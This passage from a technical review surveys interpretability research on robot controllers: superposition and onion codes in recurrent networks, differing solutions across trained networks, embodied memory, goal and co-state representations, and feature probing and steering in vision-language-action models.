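The state is the sum of the directions for whichever features are on. To read a feature, the network takes the dot product of the state with that feature's direction and checks whether it exceeds, say, 0.4:

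| Features on | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The code works when one or two features are active, but it can't distinguish all three being active from none. It is therefore worth using if the three features rarely occur together. Even when the code works, the features interfere, since turning on feature 2 halves the reading for feature 1.

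Recurrence may itself encourage superposition, because the single vector that the network passes forward at every step has to hold whatever the policy needs at any stage of the task. Early in a task, a household robot might need to remember which cup hides a block, and later whether a drawer is locked. If it never needs both at once, the two can share directions with little interference.

Recurrence also makes interference more harmful, because errors feed back into the network at the next step. Suppose a memory keeps 99% of its value per step and interference adds 0.01 each time. The error builds up towards 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, as large as the signal. Stable fixed points can remove small errors before they accumulate, but they also take up room in the state. How much superposition a recurrent policy uses will therefore depend on its task, and can't be inferred from the number of units alone.

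In recorded hidden states, superposition shows up as a direction that follows one variable in one stage of a task and an unrelated variable in another. A probe trained only on the first stage will give false readings in the second, so the training and test runs should both cover every stage. Sparse autoencoders suit this problem because they allow more features than units and assume that few features are active at once. The features they find still need causal tests. In the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, removing the most active features mostly did no more damage than removing random ones.

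### Codes that use size instead of direction

All these remedies assume that each variable has its own direction, even if the directions overlap. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found networks for which this is false. They trained GRUs to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. While repeating, the network received each symbol it produced as its next input. Networks with 48 to 1,024 units all reproduced at least 95% of test sequences exactly.

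The researchers first guessed that each position in the sequence had its own directions in the hidden state. To test this, they searched for the rotation of the state that best separated the positions, then patched the directions for some positions from one run into another. The output should then have combined symbols from the two sequences in a predictable way. They also tried this with directions for pairs of neighbouring symbols. The table gives the percentage of outputs that came out exactly as predicted, including those from a third method that they devised later:

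| Intervention | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions for single symbols | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Directions for pairs | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Change of size | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

The linear methods worked well in large networks but failed almost completely in the two smallest. The GRUs' gates suggested why. In the largest network, gates closed sharply at different positions, freezing different units to hold different symbols. In the 64-unit network, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each new symbol entered the state at a smaller scale than the one before. The network represented a symbol with the same direction wherever it appeared in the sequence, and encoded its position in the magnitude.

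The number 0.314 stores the digits 3, 1 and 4 in much the same way, each at a tenth the scale of the last. A linear probe can only multiply this number by a constant and add another, so it can't extract the second digit, which climbs from 0 to 9 and starts again each time the first digit goes up. The GRU reads its memory from the largest scale down. It outputs the dominant symbol, receives that symbol back as input and subtracts it from the state, which exposes the next one. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation.

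To test the idea, they learned a vector for each symbol and a scale for each position. They replaced a symbol by subtracting its vector and adding the new symbol's vector, both scaled for that position. This method, the third in the table, worked in 87% of cases with 64 units, but in only 21% when they fixed the parameters that set how the scale changes with position.

Nonlinear probes that tried to read the whole sequence at once also failed to decode the code, but a probe designed to decode and remove one symbol at a time was 98% accurate. A nonlinear probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that information is missing, because the probe may have the wrong form for the code.

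Changing the size also worked in the largest network, where the directions for single symbols succeeded completely, so the intervention alone doesn't show which code a network uses. The case for the onion code in small networks also depends on the gates and on the failure of the linear methods. The researchers checked that those methods could succeed in small networks by applying them to ones that did not receive their own outputs as input.

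Giving each symbol a separate direction at each position would take about 300 directions, but 64 units allow at most 64 directions at right angles to each other. An onion code needs only 30 directions, but it suits memories that the network reads in a fixed order, and it may not appear in more complex tasks. A robot that repeats a memorised series of movements would be a good place to look for an onion code, because its sensors feed information about each movement back to the network.

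### Many solutions to one task

An explanation that is right about one network can be wrong about another trained on the same task. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* measured how similar such networks are by training 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. The networks covered four architectures and various sizes and settings, with 30 random starts for each combination.

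One task was to store three bits, as in Sussillo and Barak's network. The hidden states clustered by architecture, but the fixed points were much more consistent. The researchers drew each network as a graph of its fixed points and the routes between them. These graphs were very similar across architectures, although the researchers left out networks with an unusual number of fixed points (under 10% of the networks), which makes the agreement look a little stronger than it was.

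The same study found that, on a task that involved adding up noisy signals, trained networks could have higher similarity scores with untrained networks than with trained networks that used a different activation function. A high similarity score is therefore poor evidence that two networks solve a task in the same way.

On other tasks, networks' solutions are less alike. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that networks trained with identical settings reached qualitatively different solutions. In *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023), some networks stored numbers at fixed points and others in the timing of an oscillation. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) also reports several internal structures for one task. In its networks, fast units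 generated the beta and gamma rhythms, but units with a wide range of time constants contributed to the theta rhythm, so a unit's time constant did not reliably indicate its function.

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, looked for what makes solutions more or less alike. They trained 3,400 networks on four tasks and compared how their hidden states changed over time, their weights, and how well they coped with trials or delays twice as long as in training:

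| Change in training | Hidden-state dynamics | Weights | Performance on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | more alike | less alike | more alike |
| More reshaping of the network's initial features | more alike | less alike | less alike |
| Larger network | more alike | more alike | more alike |
| Penalty for dense or high-rank weights | more alike | more alike | more alike |

The result for harder tasks is encouraging for robotics, because robot controllers face more demands than these small networks do. It also suggests that an explanation based on a network's dynamics is more likely to apply to another network than one based on particular weights. But the harder tasks mostly added copies of the same problem or longer delays, so the trend may not hold for tasks that combine vision, memory and movement.

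Networks may also agree because of the training method rather than the task. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, trained 40 networks to add up one of two noisy signals, depending on a cue. All of them stored the running total along a line of approximate fixed points. The researchers then trained another network with a penalty if its activity could be used to predict that of a standard network. It learned the task using oscillations instead of storing the total along such a line. A similar penalty produced networks that held three bits without relying on stable fixed points, so neither task requires the fixed points that training easily finds.

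Very different solutions can lie close to a trained network. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, repeatedly nudged a network's weights in directions that hardly changed its outputs, then corrected any drift in them. One of their networks stored three bits at eight fixed points. After enough nudges, the fixed points had disappeared and the network instead kept each memory within its own region of the state space, while accuracy stayed above 99.9%. The hidden state kept moving inside that region, mostly in directions that did not affect the output.

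The researchers also chose nudges to make networks as different as possible from the original. One such network was less able to recover from disturbances to its hidden state, and another lost its memories during long delays. Tests outside the training conditions can therefore reveal differences that don't show up in ordinary performance.

Someone repairing a particular robot needs an explanation of only that robot's network, but a claim that a task requires fixed points, or that a certain design produces a hierarchy, has to be tested on many networks. If five out of five networks share a feature, up to 45% of training runs could still lack it, at 95% confidence. With 50 out of 50, that upper bound drops to about 6%. Both bounds apply only to networks trained in the same way, as Qian and Pehlevan's alternatives show.

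### Memory in the body and the world

Even a complete account of the hidden state can leave out part of a robot's memory, because the robot's posture and the objects around it can also serve as reminders. A half-open drawer, for example, shows that the robot has already started opening it, so the hidden state need not hold that information.

*The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (Beer, 2003) analysed a simulated agent that had to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. The agent could move only left and right. Seven distance sensors fed a recurrent network of 14 neurons, and Beer used a genetic algorithm to evolve the network's weights and time constants. The best agent scored 97% on average over 10,000 random trials.

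To identify the shape, the agent first centred the object in its field of vision and then scanned back and forth across it. With a circle, the scans became smaller until the agent settled underneath, while with a diamond it eventually made a large movement away. Each movement changed what the sensors would detect next, so the agent's position at any moment depended on what it had already sensed. Neural activity alone could not explain the agent's decision, because the same activity could lead to different movements from different positions.

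One of the agent's failures also depended on this interaction. If a diamond fell exactly above the agent's centre, both halves of its symmetrical body and network received the same input. The agent therefore could not move to either side, and it caught the diamond.

Beer treats the network, body and surroundings as one dynamical system. On this view, an internal state matters mainly for how it changes the agent's response to later input, and researchers may not need to say what it represents. In *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, Clark praises Beer's analysis and describes it as an attempt to extend dynamical explanation to behaviour that seems to call for more traditional accounts. Researchers who still use the idea of representation also have reason to record the body and surroundings, because a network can store some variables internally and leave others in the world.

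Li and colleagues also treated the hidden state and the environment as one system. They found that their policies could return to a limit cycle after a disturbance to either one.

In a simulator, researchers can test whether a robot is relying on its hidden state or on its posture and surroundings by recombining them from different runs. Suppose a robot has seen a block go under the left cup in one run and under the right cup in another. While the cups still hide the block, the researcher can copy the hidden state from the left-cup run into the right-cup run. If the robot then reaches left, it is relying on its hidden state. If it reaches right, it is relying on its posture or something else in the scene. Moving a real robot's arm to a neutral position before the choice would serve a similar purpose. Resetting only the hidden state can underestimate what it held, because the robot may be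 able to recover the information by other means. After Akkaya and colleagues' resets, for example, the robot hand could quickly sense the cube's size again.

### A test on a microprocessor

Interpretation methods can go wrong in many ways, so they need testing on a system whose workings are already known. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard methods from neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. They used a simulation that reproduced every wire and all 3,510 transistors while the chip ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Engineers understand this chip completely, so Jonas and Kording could compare their results with how it actually works.

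"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes a test that removed one transistor at a time from a simulated chip and checked whether each of three games still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 were each necessary for only one or two games. These transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game needs and another does not, but a researcher could easily mistake one for a "*Donkey Kong* transistor".

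Analysing the chip's wiring was equally misleading. An algorithm sorted the transistors into several types by their connections, although the chip physically has only one type. The groups reflected real differences in function, such as storing a value or inverting a signal, but did not explain how the chip runs a program. Jonas and Kording conclude that the methods revealed interesting structure but not the hierarchy, from transistors up to instructions, that electrical engineering students learn.

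Merel and colleagues call this failure "partly a misdirection", because neuroscientists developed their methods for brains and the kinds of processing involved in biological control. Their simulated rat is closer to those systems. A small change to a trained network's hidden state usually has a small, graded effect, so directions and averages are more meaningful than they are for a chip's transistors, which switch on and off. When a designer has trained two modules for different purposes, as in the rat, researchers can also check whether their analysis recovers the difference.

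This reply justifies using the methods on networks, but it doesn't remove the problem with the *Donkey Kong* transistor. Ablating a unit in the block-lifting robot might stop it lifting but leave its other skills intact just because lifting needs more grip force. Jonas and Kording suggest that such tests would be more informative if they isolated a single operation, for example by making the chip repeat one calculation. Knowing the training objective isn't enough to identify a network's mechanism either, because networks with the same objective can use different mechanisms.

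A stronger check is to use a network whose mechanism is known. A researcher could set a network's weights by hand so that it counts lifts in an onion code, then see whether a colleague who is given only the recordings can find the count. For a similar purpose, Csordás and colleagues tested their method on small networks with linear codes and showed that it could find a linear code when there was one.

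### Training networks to be easier to read

Researchers can also train networks in ways that discourage these codes. Huang and colleagues tested penalties that either pushed many weights to zero or reduced the number of independent patterns in the recurrent weights. Both kinds made networks more alike, which should make a finding from one network more likely to apply to others. But the researchers did not test whether the networks were easier to interpret, and 50 networks could all learn the same unreadable code. They also trained every network to the same error threshold, so their comparison can't show how much a penalty would reduce performance.

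A more direct approach is to require the network to output a variable. In one task, a network had to output which of two pulses was larger. When it also had to output the size of the difference, it developed additional line attractors, and the dynamics of separate networks became more alike. Terrain reconstruction in legged robots works on the same principle, and the extra task improved walking in Pan and colleagues' humanoid. However, the designer has to choose the variable in advance.

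Readable solutions may perform worse in some conditions, and how much worse seems to depend on the task. Qian and Pehlevan's alternative networks made the relevant cue harder to decode with a linear probe, but sometimes did better than the standard networks on difficult or unfamiliar versions of a task. In a simulated search for the source of an odour, Huang and colleagues found a recurrent policy that tracked the edge of the plume instead of surging into it. This policy matched the original in normal conditions and outperformed it when the odour was sparse or the wind changed direction. But some of their other alternatives were more fragile than the networks they started from.

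In simple memory tasks, the easiest code to read holds a value steady along one direction. Qian and Pehlevan's 2026 analysis shows that this code requires more activity than a chain that amplifies the signal at the last moment. Activity uses energy in a brain, but a network running on a computer usually uses the same amount of power whether its activations are large or small, so the code's main drawback may not matter for a robot.

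Researchers may also be able to make a network more readable after training. The nudging method can adjust the weights toward any goal that changes smoothly with them, while keeping the outputs nearly fixed. Huang and colleagues used it to find unfamiliar solutions, but researchers could instead use it to give a chosen variable its own direction. The method preserves behaviour only on the sampled inputs, so a robot controller altered this way would need new tests with unfamiliar objects and terrain.

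## Goals, values and concepts reported inside robot controllers

Researchers have reported seven main kinds of representation in networks that control robots or simulated bodies. The table lists leading examples and the strongest claim the evidence supports for each: variation, decodability, use, or correct predictions in new situations.

| Representation | Network | Body | Strongest claim supported |
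|---|---|---|---|
| Primitives and switches | Recurrent networks with fast and slow units | Real humanoids | Use: without the slowest units, single actions survive but varied sequences do not |
| Physical properties | LSTM for a robot hand | Simulated hand (the policy also ran on a real one) | Decodability, for cube size |
| Terrain and contact | GRU for a four-legged robot | Real | Decodability, which training required |
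| Gait phase | Feedforward policy for a two-legged runner | Simulated | None: the phases came from body measurements, not activations |
| Goals | Two-level network for a wheeled robot | Simulated | Use, in one network |
| Goals | Recurrent network with two "intention" units | Real humanoid | Use, largely by design |
| Value gradients | Six kinds of recurrent network | None: a simulated nerve cell | Decodability, mostly no better than from the cell's true state |
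| Objects and motion concepts | Vision-language-action models | Simulated and real arms | Use, for some features whose meaning is in dispute |

No example clearly establishes the fourth claim. The evidence on goals and motion concepts comes closest, because researchers have both recorded and changed the corresponding activations.

### A goal held in two units

A goal is easiest to find in a network if the designers give it a fixed place. Yamashita and Tani (2012), in *Spontaneous Prediction Error Generation in Schizophrenia*, built such a network for a small humanoid robot. The robot had to move a cube up and down three times if the cube was on the left of a workbench, or backward and forward three times if it was 8 cm further right. An experimenter switched the cube's position at unpredictable moments.

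The network had 30 fast units with a time constant of 10 and 10 slow units with a time constant of 100. Two more units, connected only to the slow ones, held the robot's current intention. During training, the experimenters set these two units to one pair of values for the up-and-down task and another for the backward-and-forward task.

Once the robot was running, the network adjusted its own intention at every step:

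1. It started from its hidden state of 25 steps earlier and regenerated its predictions for those 25 steps, using its current intention.
2. It compared these predictions with the joint angles and cube positions that the sensors had recorded.
3. It changed the intention units in the direction that reduced the error, and repeated the process up to 10 times.
4. It predicted the next joint angles and sent them to the motors.

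When the experimenter moved the cube, the prediction error rose. The intention units then shifted to the values for the other task, and the robot changed its behaviour.

Decoding the goal from these units proves little, because the experimenters put it there. The update rule also pulled the units towards the nearest values from training, which helped them settle on one of the two goals. Prediction error was enough to select the right goal, which is the more interesting result. To test directly whether the robot uses these units, experimenters could hold them at the up-and-down values after moving the cube to the right. If the robot kept lifting the cube, its intention would be overriding its sensor input.

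### Damage that behaviour did not reveal

Yamashita and Tani then damaged the trained network by adding random noise to the connections between its slow and fast units. They ran 30 trials at each noise level.

With mild noise, the robot's behaviour looked normal, but the network's prediction error rose from time to time although nothing outside had changed. The network adjusted its intention in response, and the intention sometimes switched irregularly between the two tasks. With three times the noise setting, the robot froze in one posture or repeated the same action many times, because the process of reducing the error had driven the network into a fixed point or a limit cycle. The paper proposes the damaged network as a model of schizophrenia, in which weakened links between brain regions would generate error signals with no outside cause.

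The mild damage to the network did not show in the robot's behaviour. It did show in the intention units, which switched briefly, but anyone watching only those units would have wrongly expected the robot to change tasks. The slow units may have hidden these switches. A unit with a time constant of 100 moves only about 22% of the way to a new value in 25 steps, so a brief change in the intention units might never affect the arms.

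The behavioural check was also fairly coarse. It sorted each trial into a type of behaviour, so it could have missed small changes in timing or in the arm's path. Normal behaviour under easy conditions is weak evidence that a controller's internal states are normal too. A better test would also record the prediction error, and would move the cube during the trial to see whether the damaged robot adapted more slowly.

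### Varied choices without random numbers

In *A Neurodynamic Account of Spontaneous Behaviour*, Namikawa, Nishimoto and Tani (2011) trained a humanoid robot on a task in which nothing in the scene determined what it should do next. An assistant guided the robot's hands to pick up a cube and put it down in one of three places, choosing the place at random each time.

The trained network used no random numbers, but it moved the cube in a varied order, including combinations that were not in the training sequences. When the network started from the hidden state for a particular training sequence, the real robot reproduced that sequence for an average of 7.3 moves before departing from it.

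The variety came from chaos, in which tiny differences between hidden states grow over time. Namikawa and colleagues detected it with the maximum Lyapunov exponent, which is positive when such differences grow. This is essentially the measure from Li and colleagues' disturbance test. When the highest of the network's three levels was much slower than the others, the highest level's exponent was positive in 94 of 100 trained networks, while the middle level's was negative. When the highest level was faster, the network as a whole was still chaotic, but the chaos no longer came from that level.

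To test what the highest level did, the researchers removed all its units. Networks with a slow highest level still made each move correctly but became worse at combining moves. Where the highest level was faster, removing it also spoiled the individual moves. The lower level had separate modules for movement patterns and was trained first, so the design favoured storing movements outside the highest level. But all the networks shared that design, so the difference between them came from the time constant.

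The removal test used the network's own predictions, without the robot. On the real robot, networks with a slow highest level dropped the cube less often. With shorter training sequences, chaos was less likely, and the highest level often settled at a fixed point once the network had reproduced the sequence.

Chaos limits how far ahead a researcher can predict behaviour from a hidden state. If a measurement error of 0.001 doubled with every move, it would exceed 1 after ten moves. A researcher might therefore be able to predict the robot's next move from its slow units, but not its tenth.

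### The co-state account

In *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026), Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven propose a more general account of what a controller's hidden state contains. They argue that it acts as the co-state of optimal control theory, which measures how sensitive future cost is to the present state.

Let V(x) be the lowest total cost a controller can achieve from state x onwards. The co-state λ is the gradient of V. It has one number for each state variable, which gives the change in future cost if that variable increases slightly.

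Suppose a trolley at position x has to reach 0, and the controller sets its velocity u. At every moment the controller incurs a penalty of 2x² for the trolley being away from 0 and ½u² for moving it. The lowest possible total future penalty is then V(x) = x², so the co-state is λ = 2x. At x = 3, λ is 6, and pushing the trolley 0.01 further from 0 would add about 0.06 to that total.

Pontryagin's minimum principle uses λ to find the best action. The action should minimise its immediate cost plus its effect on the state, weighted by λ. For the trolley, this means minimising

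½u² + λu

which gives u = −λ. At x = 3, the trolley should therefore move towards 0 at a speed of 6. A controller that carries λ needs no other information about the trolley to choose its velocity.

The co-state also changes over time according to an equation of its own:

dλ/dt = −∇q − (∇ẋ) λ

Here q is the cost of being in the present state, and ∇ẋ describes how the system's motion depends on its state. The equation multiplies λ by one term and adds another, so λ enters only linearly. Leeftink and colleagues point out that some recurrent networks update their hidden states in the same way, including state-space models such as S6 and Mamba-2 and simplified versions of the GRU and LSTM. Standard GRUs and LSTMs do not, because their gates depend nonlinearly on the hidden state.

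A network of the right kind can provably carry an exact copy of the co-state, up to a fixed linear transformation. The proof assumes that the network observes the full state, has weights that match the problem and starts from the correct hidden state. In practice, policies usually start with a hidden state of zero and observe only part of the state. The proof therefore shows that a network could work this way, but not that training makes it do so.

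### What training produced and what the added loss produced

The usual account is that a hidden state estimates quantities the sensors can't measure, such as a robot's velocity. A probe often can't distinguish this from the co-state account. For the trolley, the co-state λ is always twice the position, so any linear probe that can read the position can also read λ.

Leeftink and colleagues therefore chose a task in which the co-state is not a linear function of the state. The policy had to bring a simulated nerve cell with two state variables to rest while observing only its voltage. They computed the correct co-states for 500 optimal runs. They then trained six kinds of network, each from ten random starts, and fitted linear probes to the hidden states.

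Their baseline was a linear probe that received the cell's true state. It predicted the co-state with an R² of 0.870 on the optimal runs. They recalculated this ceiling for the states that each policy visited, so the differences below are not simply the scores minus 0.870:

| Network | R², reward only | Difference from ceiling | R², with added loss | Difference from ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
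| LSTM | 0.727 | −0.140 | 0.932 | +0.066 |
| GRU | 0.870 | +0.003 | 0.950 | +0.088 |
| minGRU | 0.885 | +0.024 | 0.915 | +0.055 |
| minLSTM | 0.864 | +0.003 | 0.920 | +0.060 |
| LRU | 0.865 | +0.008 | 0.867 | +0.033 |
| S6 | 0.909 | +0.049 | 0.920 | +0.060 |

After ordinary training on reward, only S6 was clearly above the ceiling. Four others were close to it, as expected if they had only estimated the cell's state, and the LSTM was well below it. The networks in the lower four rows are all of the kind the proof covers, so having the right form of update was not enough.

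Even the S6 result does not show that the network uses a co-state. The network's 64 units can hold many nonlinear functions of the cell's two variables, and a linear probe may be able to combine these into a co-state even if the network never uses one. A good control would be to probe for another nonlinear function of the same variables that has no role in choosing the action.

The task also guarantees part of the result. The best action is proportional to one of the co-state's two components, and each policy computed its action as a weighted sum of its hidden state. That component must therefore be decodable from the hidden state of any policy that acts well.

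During reinforcement learning, a second network, the critic, estimates future reward, and the gradient of its estimate serves as a stand-in for the co-state. The added loss penalises the policy when a linear function of its hidden state does not match this gradient. This raised the probe score for every network and put all but the LRU clearly above the ceiling. The GRU scored highest, though it is outside the class that the theory describes. Leeftink and colleagues conclude that the training objective matters more than the kind of network. But since the loss rewards this kind of decodability, the higher scores are weak evidence of what networks learn without it.

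They also tried the loss on two simulated humanoids. The Berkeley Humanoid had to follow joystick commands over rough ground, and the Unitree H1 had to follow commands and a set gait on flat ground. The loss raised the average return of LSTM, GRU and S6 policies on both robots, and it stabilised the GRU's training on the Berkeley Humanoid. On the H1, S6 had the best returns without the loss and improved only slightly with it. The LSTM gained the most and had the highest return overall.

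This ordering matches the one in the nerve-cell task, where the loss improved the LSTM's probe score most and S6's least, but with only three kinds of network, the match could be a coincidence. The humanoid experiments show that the loss is useful for training, but not that an ordinary walking policy represents a co-state. As with terrain reconstruction, the extra task may just help the network learn better features.

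Researchers could test whether a humanoid policy trained only on reward uses a co-state. They would find the direction in its hidden state that best predicts how much future reward the robot will lose by leaning forward, then push the hidden state along that direction. If the policy uses the direction as a co-state, the robot should lean back.

### Vision-language-action models

Much of the recent work on reading robot controllers concerns vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Most are transformers, as *Progress Probes P²* (2026) notes, and so have no recurrent hidden state. They process the current images and instruction afresh at each decision. Papers on VLAs often use "hidden state" to mean the activations at one layer, which the model does not pass on to its next decision.

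Probes, ablation, patching, added directions and sparse autoencoders work on any vector of activations, so they carry over to vision-language-action models (VLAs). Fixed-point searches, time constants and memory resets require a state that persists from one decision to the next, so they don't apply to VLAs without one. Researchers also have to repeat an edit to such a VLA at every decision if they want it to last. Leeftink and colleagues mention that some VLAs now have recurrent backbones, and the methods for studying dynamics would apply to those.

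OpenVLA and π0.5 appear in many of the studies. OpenVLA has 7 billion parameters and outputs each movement as seven tokens, each with 256 possible values. π0.5 has about 3 billion parameters, with a vision-language backbone and a separate "action expert" that gradually turns random noise into a smooth sequence of movements.

### Steering speed and height

Each neuron in a transformer's feedforward layers adds a fixed vector to the layer's output. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) compared these vectors with the vocabulary of the language model the VLA was built from to find which words each neuron favoured. They picked groups of neurons that favoured words such as "fast" or "slow" and held their activations constant.

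In simulation, OpenVLA's gripper moved 27.73% further on average with the "fast" neurons held on than with the "slow" ones. This comparison doesn't show how much either group changed the gripper's normal behaviour. On a real arm controlled by a related model, π0-FAST, the "low" and "slow" neurons had the intended effects, but the "high" and "fast" neurons gave results similar to the unedited model. Random neurons also made little difference, which suggests the choice of neurons mattered.

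Only the height test changed the real arm's movement. In the speed test, the arm carried out the unedited model's actions while the researchers recorded what the edited models would have done. The training demonstrations had also varied in height and speed, so the edits were selecting among movements the model had been trained on.

Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, used linear probes instead. Their probes predicted the robot's state and actions in four VLAs, and generally predicted the state better than the actions. Predicting the state is a weak test for models that receive joint readings as input. To steer π0.5, they checked a probe's output at each decision. If it was outside a chosen range, they made the smallest change to the activations that would bring it back, as Taufeeque and colleagues did in their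 Sokoban network. In simulation and on a real arm, the robot kept to the chosen limits better and still performed its tasks, with about 1% more computation.

### Features that matter at key moments

Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, looked for important features without choosing concepts in advance. They identified key moments from the path of the robot's gripper, such as the start of a lift, and grouped similar moments. They then used sparse autoencoders to find features whose activity changed at those moments. The table gives the percentage of simulated tasks completed after setting one feature to zero, averaged over the top few features of each kind:

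| Part of the model | No edit | Features that change at key moments | Most active features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0 | 48.8 | 63.5 | 68.7 |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.8 | 94.2 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 5 | 96.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 73.0 |

In OpenVLA, a feature's timing was a better guide to its importance than its overall activity. In π0.5's action expert, removing almost any highly active feature stopped the robot from completing its task. This shows that the expert is sensitive to edits but reveals little about what the features represent. In the backbone, removing one feature had little effect, perhaps because other features carried the same information.

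Jin and colleagues kept the original activations and added only the difference that each edit made to the autoencoder's output, instead of replacing the activations with the autoencoder's imperfect copy. This mattered because converting OpenVLA's layer 31 activations into features and back, without removing any features, lowered success from 68.0% to 34.8%. Doing the same at layer 24 lowered success to 0.2%, even though the copy captured 99.8% of the variance. The feature-removal experiments on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model lacked a control of this kind.

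Amplifying a feature could also change a movement without making the robot fail its task. At 1.5 times its normal strength, one feature made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher on average, and another feature in a different task added 7.2 cm. All 50 trials succeeded. But the researchers had tried six features in each task, and one of these two came from the random group. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that single features can adjust a lift than that the ranking finds the right ones.

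Control was less precise in a test on a real robot. The robot had to approach either red or yellow chips. Scaling features in the action expert changed how close it came to the right ones, but did not reliably control which colour it approached. The researchers kept the edits small because stronger ones could cause large and dangerous movements.

### Replaying one task in another scene

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) recorded a model's activations during one task, then patched them into the same model at every step of another task in a different scene. They argued that if the activations represented a concept such as "pick up the cup", the robot should look for the cup in the new scene. If the activations represented a movement to a fixed place, the robot should go to where the cup had been in the first scene.

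By the researchers' measure, π0.5 followed the recorded movement rather than the new task in 99.6% of cases across 1,968 episodes, and completed the new task in only 2.6%. Two other models followed the recorded movement less often, SmolVLA in 52.1% of cases and GR00T N1.5 in 57.0%. On a real arm, π0.5 performed the recorded task in all 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. When the researchers moved the recorded object 10 to 15 cm, the arm still went to the object's old position in all 50 trials. They conclude that the model stores movements tied to fixed coordinates.

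The patch itself may explain much of this result. At every step, the researchers replaced the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, which directly determine the movement. This is close to playing back recorded commands, which would make the arm repeat the old movement whatever the activations represented. On the real arm, they also reused the random noise from which the model had generated the original movement, making the patch even closer to playback. Without the patch, the same policy reached for the object in its new position.

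Changing the part of the model that processes language gives better evidence about goals, because the rest of the model still has to turn the goal into a movement. In four of the five vision-language-action models (VLAs), editing the positions of the instruction's words restored the choice of goal when the instruction was missing, while random edits and edits for the wrong task did not. The edit had no effect on the fifth model, which had no separate vision-language pathway.

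The models also encode the instruction but don't always follow it. Linear probes could identify the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy in every VLA. Yet when told not to do a task, π0.5 completed it in 29 of 30 trials. With no instruction, its success rate was 31.6% when the scene made the task fairly obvious and 5.8% when the scene allowed several goals. With the correct instruction, its success rate was over 90% in both cases. Grant and colleagues conclude that the models rely on language mainly when vision leaves the goal unclear, although this pattern was much stronger in some models than in others.

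### How general the features are

Fine-tuned VLAs often fail on new objects and scenes, as Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*. This raises the question of whether their features represent reusable skills or memories of particular demonstrations. Swann and colleagues found some features that corresponded to short movements or to the meaning of objects and instructions, and others that corresponded to individual training episodes. Fine-tuning on a small dataset increased memorisation, while larger datasets favoured general features.

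Grant and colleagues, by contrast, found that cutting the fine-tuning data to about a tenth barely changed their replay result. The two findings are compatible if the replay test mostly measures how well the last layers reproduce a recorded movement, because that would not depend on how much the model had memorised.

The results also depend on how features are sorted. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) describes four statistics that Swann and colleagues introduced for sorting them: the share of episodes in which a feature is active, how often it switches on, how long it stays on and how strong it is. A feature that is active in only one episode is probably a memory of that episode, but one that is active in every episode may not be general. For example, if a soup can is always in the same place during training, a feature for the can and a feature for the place will have identical statistics.

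"General" can also mean either that a feature contributes to many tasks or that it keeps working when objects move. Jin and colleagues have evidence that features contribute to many tasks, since removing a feature chosen for one task harmed other tasks almost as much. *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions* (2025) also reports that a model could recombine skills. The researchers averaged the model's activations at the instruction's words over several demonstrations of each task. Blending the averages for two tasks produced a combination of their behaviours.

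Neither result shows that a skill works in a new place. Grant and colleagues report that the model in the blending study associated object names with the places where those objects appeared in its demonstrations. They also cite a benchmark in which small changes in object positions reduced OpenVLA's success to zero and π0.5's to at most 38%. But their own real arm could follow a displaced object. How much a VLA relies on familiar positions therefore seems to depend on the model and its training.

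A researcher could test whether a "reach for the cup" feature represents the cup or a memorised movement with a grid of actions and positions, like the one used for the humanoid's cube. The researcher would amplify the feature with the cup in several unfamiliar places. The arm should move to the cup's current position if the feature represents the cup, and to the cup's usual position if it represents a memorised movement.

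### Reading the vector between a slow and a fast module

Some newer robot controllers combine a slow vision-language module with a fast module that produces movements. In *Fast-in-Slow* (2025), the slow module's activations guide the fast module for several steps before they update. *LeVERB* (2025) describes a humanoid in which a single vector carries the instruction from the slow module to the fast one, and the fast module sends nothing back. These vectors are a natural place to look for a plan, because the designer knows where information passes from one module to the other.

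*DIAL* (2026) takes a first step towards reading such a signal. Its slow module predicts the features of a future scene and passes them to the fast module. The researchers used PCA to reduce these features to three numbers for each part of the image, then displayed the numbers as colours. For the instruction "Pick up the silver iPhone", the map differed from that of the present scene and resembled that of the actual future scene, especially around the phone and the container where it belonged.

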